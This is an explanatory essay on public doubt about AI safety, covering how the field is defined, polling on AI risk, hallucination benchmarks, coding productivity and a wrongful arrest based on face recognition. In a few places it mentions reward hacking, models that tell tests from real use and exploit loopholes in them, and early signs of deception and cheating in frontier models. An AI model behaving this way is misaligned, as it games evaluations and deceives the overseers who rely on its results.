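# Public doubt about AI safety as a field, and the strongest concrete arguments for AI risk

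## What AI safety is, and four ways of doubting it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It covers problems ranging from voice-cloning fraud and misleading advice to the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field began taking its present form in the mid-2010s, as organisations started putting AI systems to practical use. Some of its many critics doubt that it is a real field.

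Much of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text. Engineers set up the model as a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections vary in strength. A training procedure adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes, so engineers do not write the rules by which the model answers. The resulting model can be very capable but hard to predict, even for its developers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent can repair a program by opening the files, changing them and running the result, whereas a chatbot suggests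 how to make the repair.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. One form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting the way people grade it instead of doing what they asked. Alignment is a large part of AI safety, which also covers misuse. For example, a model that drafts a convincing letter for a scammer does what its user intends, but the letter can still cause harm.

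AI ethics, a neighbouring field, deals with the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, mostly in systems already in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two fields to different origins. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people, and later developed a technical agenda. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its researchers ask whose interests a system serves and whom it harms.

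### A broad sense and a narrow one

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the broad definition of the field the "Safety Conception", under which a project counts as AI safety if and only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. They expect that many researchers would accept this definition if asked. But they argue that, in practice, many people in the field use a narrower "Catastrophic Conception", under which AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. These include existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

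Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is how people in the field describe it. For example, a 2024 study of the community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described its members as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to the field on the simple account, yet researchers often treat it as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collected quotations and mission statements rather than running a survey, so their evidence shows that the narrow usage is prominent but not how many researchers share it.

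Wrongful arrest through face recognition is a good test of how the ambiguity affects an argument. In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams after a routine identity check turned up Maryland warrants for bank fraud. She had never been to Maryland. According to Yu and Wessler's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, a bank investigator had sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. Detectives thought the two faces looked similar and did not check whether she could have been in Maryland at the time. She spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler count her as one of fourteen people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongfully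 arrested after a false match.

Suppose a critic says that AI safety is speculation and ignores people like Williams, and a defender replies that her case is exactly the kind of harm AI safety exists to prevent. The critic is using the narrow sense of the term and the defender the broad one, so they could agree on every fact about the software and the police and still go on arguing. The ambiguity may also lead either of them to a faulty inference without noticing. The defender may wrongly conclude from Williams's jail term that warnings about human extinction are sound, or the critic may wrongly conclude from the weakness of some argument about extinction that nobody needs to study AI harm.

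A further objection, which has some force, is that the police did the damage and not the AI. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let another man's suit over a false match go ahead against the detective, who denies wrongdoing. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". But the harm required both a false match and an officer who trusted it, so work on either can prevent the next case. On the simple account, more accurate software and a rule that police must corroborate a match would both be AI safety. Compensation for the person arrested would mostly not be, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat justice for people already harmed as a separate goal.

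Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad sense. One reason they give is that mild and severe harms often share a cause: a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. They also argue that funders and governments will do better if they judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent than if they exclude some by definition. Some worry that work on catastrophes would then suffer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still earn priority on merit, though they suspect that it would not. Their advice about the term is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how to compare the known harm of wrongful arrests with the uncertain harm of events that have never happened. Ranking projects by merit requires that comparison, and it is much of what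 the two camps disagree about.

The camps mostly ignore each other in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers from both fields and found that 95.4% did not engage with the tensions between them. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. However, they sorted by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

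### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the nearest thing to an official account of the subject. The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, mandated the series. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Reviewers included companies that build AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it acknowledges that contributors differ on how severe the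 risks may become.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into three categories:

- **Misuse** covers harm that people do on purpose with AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.
- **Malfunction** covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. It includes ordinary unreliability, and also loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.
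- **Systemic risk** comes from widespread use across society, even where no single system has failed and nobody means harm. Effects on jobs and on people's capacity to think and choose for themselves belong here.

The report acknowledges that its categories overlap. It is the most prominent document with "AI safety" in its title, but it covers only general-purpose AI, and only what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of capability. It no longer covers bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition addressed. The arrest of Kimberlee Williams is also outside its scope, because a face recognition program does only one job and so is not general-purpose AI.

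Other official bodies draw the boundary differently. *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, counts a very similar arrest as harm from an AI system, although such entries do not represent the OECD's official views. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, has a wider scope that includes human rights, democracy and child safety.

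### Four doubts

People who say AI safety is not a real field may mean different things, and an answer to one doubt may not address the others.

Some think the technology is too weak to be dangerous. Anyone who uses a chatbot for long will see it hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact, and may reasonably wonder how it could threaten anybody. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems did well on expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. This doubt is about what AI systems can do, so measurements of their capabilities are directly relevant. It also assumes that only competent machines are dangerous, but Williams was jailed because of a machine's mistake.

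Others accept that AI may be powerful but deny that the research is science, because they doubt anyone can study the behaviour of systems that do not exist. The field's publishing habits add to this doubt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that much new safety research appears as preprints and blog posts before or instead of formal peer review. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a mixture of speculative theory about advanced systems and experiments on existing models. These need to be judged separately, since the doubt may be fair to some parts of the field and unfair to others.

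Another complaint is that people who warn about AI stand to gain from doing so. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting it, and researchers who study catastrophe need funders who fear one. Such a motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, though it doesn't make the warning false. Self-interest can also favour a particular kind of warning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention "safety-washing", in which developers talk about future catastrophes while resisting regulation that would bind them now.

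Finally, some critics say the field works on the wrong harms. They argue that attention to unlikely but enormous risks draws talent and money away from the harms AI already causes, which fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument". It is a dispute about priorities, aimed at AI safety in the narrow sense. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous, because a critic who cites present harms has already granted that AI can do serious harm.

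### Four grades of evidence

Claims about AI risk rest on very different kinds of support, and much confusion comes from treating one kind as if it were another.

| Grade | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | People have suffered a loss or injury in which an AI system played a part | Williams's six months in jail |
| Behaviour observed | An AI system has done something troubling, in a test or in use, whether or not it hurt anyone | Models that tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test |
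| Capability measured | A test shows what a system can do when someone directs it | An agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition |
| Projection | Someone infers a claim about future systems from present ones or from a trend | The claim that people could lose control of advanced AI |

The examples in the lower three rows come from Bengio and colleagues, who say the evidence is robust for some of the risks they cover but depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. The grades measure how directly the evidence supports a claim, not how bad the outcome would be, so a projection can concern something far worse than any harm on record. A risk's grade can also change. Bengio said in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception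 and cheating in frontier models among the new findings. Those concerns have moved from projection to observed behaviour, but that does not by itself make them harms.

A strong and concrete argument for a risk includes a mechanism and a grade for its evidence, and few of its premises lack support. The argument about face recognition meets all three conditions. The software searches a database for faces that resemble a picture, so the top match can be an innocent lookalike. Police may then put that person's photograph in a line-up beside people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way. Cases support every step, and a reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong, which isn't possible with a claim like "AI will undermine society".

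Each unsupported premise that an argument needs makes its conclusion less certain. If an argument needs five independent premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With two such premises it is 64%. Real premises are seldom independent, and there may be several routes to the same outcome, so this calculation is only a rough guide. A 33% chance of grave harm would still be ample reason to act, but that argument relies on the size of the stakes, and anyone who makes it should say so and not present the harm as likely.

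## What surveys show about public doubt

Pollsters have asked people how worried they are about AI, whom they trust with it and what rules they want. No major poll seems to have included a question on whether AI safety is a real field of research, so nobody knows what share of the public thinks it isn't. But polls cover some of the beliefs behind the four doubts. The results suggest that most people in the United States and Britain take the dangers of AI seriously, and that most Americans distrust the companies building it.

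### How worried people are

The most detailed recent figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey of American adults published on 30 September 2026, after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents. In it, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. While 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. In their day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected the opposite.

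Some 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Nearly half (47%) wanted companies to slow development, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

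People may distrust AI executives because they think the warnings about AI are marketing or because they think the executives are reckless. The shares of respondents who distrusted the leaders and who wanted independent standards are so large that at least 60% must have done both. That combination makes more sense for people who fear AI than for people who think the danger is invented. People also see mixed motives in the industry. In a May 2026 poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% said AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

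Many people who are unconcerned about human survival still seem to want safety rules. Only 9% opposed the standards, so most of the 25% who were unconcerned did not oppose them.

Americans were already worried about AI before the warnings of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, concern has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

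The question is about daily life, so the answers reflect worries about work and privacy as well as catastrophe. In the same June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

Other American polls broadly agree. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said "too quickly", but large majorities in both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and the public would rather slow development than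 stop it.

British figures are similar. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity and 20% were not. This concern has grown recently. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI (YouGov, 2023). YouGov reported a ten-point increase in 2023, when ChatGPT and the first prominent extinction warnings were in the news. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten of the British public worry about AI's economic effects.

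Americans who have not used AI recently are more pessimistic about it than heavy users, but many regular users are worried too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a summer survey of 1,320 American adults. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years and 9% expected a positive one. Heavy users were evenly split, at 29% each. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this difference does not show that using AI reassures people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users surveyed in August 2026 said they were worried about AI.

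### How the wording changes the answer

These percentages depend partly on how pollsters ask. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the gap varied with the answer options. Offering a middle option makes a large difference because many people choose it.

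The table shows the effect in four surveys. One is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a separate Pew study of 5,119 adults.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
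| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Effect on the United States over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Good or harm in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | Not offered |

About a third of Americans come out as positive about AI when a survey question has no middle option, compared with less than a fifth when it has one. The questions also differ in subject and time span, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference. A middle answer is hard to interpret because it may come from someone who has weighed both sides or from someone who has never thought about the issue. In a British survey of 2,000 people (Simperl, 2026), between 26% and 34% neither agreed nor disagreed with each of six general statements about AI. Many of them may not have made up their minds.

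Questions about extinction need even more care. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", so not all of the 73% who were concerned expect a catastrophe. In a different American survey in 2026, YouGov asked about concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned while 45% were not. YouGov's question did not name AI, and it was about an outcome that *will* happen, while Quinnipiac's was about one that *could*. Either difference may have lowered the share who were concerned.

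Fewer people mention loss of control when they have to name a risk themselves. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Pew asked the 57% who rated the risks of AI as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of that group, was that AI erodes human skills and connections. Another 17% of the group, or about 10% of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. Most people worry about AI threatening humanity when a pollster raises it, but for most of them it does not seem to be the main worry.

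Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser left out every poll that used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join online. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random, the figure was 3%. Some people on opt-in panels may click through carelessly to collect a payment, which inflates apparent support for rare opinions. YouGov's panels are opt-in, though the company adjusts its samples to match the population. Its British result of 75% is at least close to Quinnipiac's 73%, which came from calls to random telephone numbers.

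Random recruitment has its own weakness because most people decline to take part. Kennedy and colleagues report a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers by age, education, party and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, if people who distrust technology are less willing to join survey panels, the polls could understate the true level of worry.

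The rise in concern is probably real and not a result of Pew changing its question. The 2021 question described AI as "computer programs" that learn tasks such as recognising speech, and later versions dropped the description. But concern was almost the same in 2021 and 2022, and the big jump came afterwards, when the wording was constant.

### Doubting AI and doubting the field

When Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans to consider everything they had heard or read about AI, 21% said it had been made a bigger deal than it really is, 36% said a smaller deal, and 36% said the descriptions were about right.

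Even among the 21%, not everyone doubts that AI is risky. A person may choose "bigger deal" because they find the products disappointing, or because they think the promised benefits or the warnings are exaggerated. Only 6% of respondents in the same survey rated the risks of AI to society as low or very low. So at most six of those 21 percentage points can be people who think both that AI is overblown and that its risks are low, and the rest either see at least a medium risk or aren't sure. The word "sceptical" is just as ambiguous. In spring 2026, 38% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they felt sceptical about advances in AI, which could mean they doubted that the advances were real or that they were good.

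Concern about AI is also different from confidence in the people who study its dangers. Someone may fear AI because she thinks nobody knows how to make it safe, or think the danger is small because she assumes competent engineers are handling it. The level of public concern is therefore weak evidence of whether people respect or dismiss AI safety as a field.

Several polls bear indirectly on public doubt about AI safety. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These results show that people think the problem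 deserves effort, but not whether they think anyone is doing the work well, and most of those who agreed may never have heard of a particular project. People also tend to agree with a statement when the question offers no rival view.

Support for independent standards is similar evidence. It suggests that many people think someone could write useful standards and check compliance, but they may want standards without knowing whether the methods exist. Confidence in the institutions that would apply them is low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

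Perhaps the most relevant survey question is about safety testing, a large part of the field's work. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how far testing an AI system can prevent people from using it for harmful purposes. The answers ran from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". The results cannot show what the public as a whole believes, because the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the experiment was about changes of opinion.

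*Negative perception of scientists working on AI* (Walter and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of thousands of American adults from 2024 and 2025. Respondents judged scientists on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. They rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because of a low score for prudence, and in particular a belief that AI science has unintended consequences. Politics and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists less well than opinions of climate scientists, and ratings of AI scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025.

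People could easily misread this result in an argument about AI safety. "Scientists working on AI" covers both the engineers who build new models and the people who test them for dangers, and most respondents probably had the builders in mind. Many safety researchers make a similar complaint that AI scientists are imprudent. The complaint may still harm the safety field if the public does not distinguish the people who warn about the technology from the people who make it.

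### What changes people's minds

Opinions about AI risk can change within an hour, at least among people who choose to hear about it. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the discussion, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

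About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though two people are too few to establish a pattern. The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weaknesses in the argument, and the survey data cannot show which.

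The audience was also unusual. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. That survey, however, did not tell people to assume unimpeded development, as this one did. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing him.

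Hou and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes how people think about it. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned participants to read different packets of articles. Two packets were about language models and two were about systems that recommend films or products. In each pair, one packet used human language, such as describing how models "think", and the other made the same points without it. A fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained extracts from published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers kept the responses of the 815 who passed a comprehension test.

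Describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on opinions about loss of control, responsibility for harm, replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's overall effect on society, but the warnings of danger had a substantial effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people fear AI mainly because journalists write about it as if it were a person. It also shows that people respond to what a warning says, at least for a few minutes. However, only 97 people in the final sample had read the Doomsday packet, and the researchers did not vary its contents, so it is unclear which of its arguments changed people's opinions. Hou and colleagues add that describing AI in human terms might still matter if people encounter it repeatedly over months or years.

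*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which warnings about extinction raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms.

It is less clear whether a concrete harm moves people more than a warning about extinction. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* provides some indirect evidence. Diffusion played five policy messages to British respondents, who rated how persuasive each one was from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100. The messages that scored highest all named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody and offered no concrete plan did well while people were listening, but lost their appeal on reflection and divided people along party lines.

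This makes it plausible that a case such as Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest, with a named police force and an obvious remedy, would persuade more people than a general warning. But Diffusion compared concrete messages with vaguely hopeful ones, and a warning about extinction can also name a company, describe a consequence and propose a law. A fair test would randomly assign people to read about a present harm or an extinction risk, described in equally specific terms, and check weeks later whether they had acted on it.

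## The doubt that comes from using AI tools that make mistakes

For many people, doubt about AI safety comes from using AI and not from reading about it. A chatbot drafts a decent letter and then invents a quotation or gets a simple sum wrong. Someone with this experience might reason as follows:

1. The AI tools I use are handy but often wrong.
2. Something so often wrong cannot do serious harm.
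3. Future systems will be much the same.
4. So there is little for AI safety to study.

People who complain that AI tools make mistakes are largely right, even about the best models of late 2026. But to conclude from this that AI poses little risk, they must also assume that unreliable tools are harmless and that the tools won't improve, and the evidence is against both assumptions.

### How often the tools are wrong

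Americans are almost evenly split on whether they trust AI to provide accurate information. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, while 45% trusted it not much or not at all.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, regularly publishes hallucination rates for the leading ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain how its test works. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and they are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Each has one short answer, such as a date or a number. The model cannot search the web or use other tools, and the testers instruct it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

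incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is very different from how often it is wrong overall. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and given a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%, although it answered only about 12% of all the questions incorrectly.

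The table repeats this calculation for three other models, using results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
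| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | 4% | about 2 |

OpenAI's newest models also guess a lot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the hallucination rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The most capable model is not always the most trustworthy. Google's two Gemini models know less than Claude Fable 5.2 but say far fewer false things, because they usually decline to answer when they don't know.

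Most people ask easier questions than these, and many chatbots can look things up, so the everyday error rate is probably lower. But according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it evaluated. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier and involved older models.

AI also produces a lot of work that is merely poor. A study by Reimers and Waldfogel, cited in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Even the strongest models can be frustrating to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to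 work out what the user wants. He reports that most feedback on the model has been negative.

### What programmers gain

AI tools also have real benefits, which researchers have measured best in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

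Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The extra work does not seem to have been padding, because the typical change became larger and developers did not undo a greater share of changes afterwards. But the company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry.

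AI tools increase the amount of code programmers write more than the amount of software they finish. Demirer and colleagues studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can use). This is probably because people still have to review the code, combine it and launch the product, so work piles up at those stages when code is written faster.

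Consumers have gained even less. New apps have become more common in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit. Overall, "handy but often wrong" fairly describes many users' experience, though the tools are more useful than that to people who can check the results.

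### Why error-prone tools can still do harm

A mistake does damage when somebody acts on it, as the detectives did in Kimberlee Williams's case. Lawyers have made a similar error with chatbots. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The chatbots caused this harm because they worked well enough for lawyers to trust them but still made mistakes.

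People could prevent much of this by checking, but they may check less as AI produces more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo or repair more changes than before, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered. But a serious flaw can stay hidden in a program for years, and the study ended ten months after the company set its target.

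*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern in open-source AI projects. People were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to review pull requests that showed signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

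A more accurate tool is not necessarily safer, because its users may check it less. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20% of cases, and its user checks 90% of its answers and catches every error among them. Then 2% of all answers are errors that get through. If a better tool is wrong in only 5% of cases, but its user trusts it more and checks only half of its answers, 2.5% get through. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the harm depends on both the error rate and how people respond to it.

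Unreliable tools are also useful to people who mean harm, because an attacker can often keep trying until one attempt works. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, and the task fails if any step goes wrong. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. That is too unreliable for a business's payroll, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.36)^10, or about 99%.

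| Reliability per step | Chance that one attempt at 20 steps succeeds | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The calculation depends on three conditions. The first is that attempts are independent, which is rarely fully true. If an agent fails because it lacks essential knowledge, it will probably fail in the same way all ten times. The second is that the attacker can try again after a failure. A burglar who sets off the alarm on the first try can't make nine more attempts, and a defender may notice a failed computer intrusion and close the gap. The third is that the attacker can recognise a success. These conditions suit a scammer who writes to thousands of strangers and needs only a few replies, or a hacker who can try the same trick on many systems, but not a plan that depends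 on one difficult physical step.

Retrying helps anyone, honest or not, who can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. A programmer with a good automated test, for example, can let an agent fail nine times and keep the tenth result. But retrying does little for a patient who asks about a medicine and cannot tell which of ten answers is correct. An ordinary user's frustration with a system is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do with it.

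### How quickly an impression goes out of date

Many people seem to expect AI to stay roughly as it is. YouGov asked Americans how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years, and the answers were almost the same. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals and 28% thought it would be in a decade. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%. About a fifth of respondents were unsure in each case.

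Recent results make this expectation hard to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to explore to find out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all of the puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

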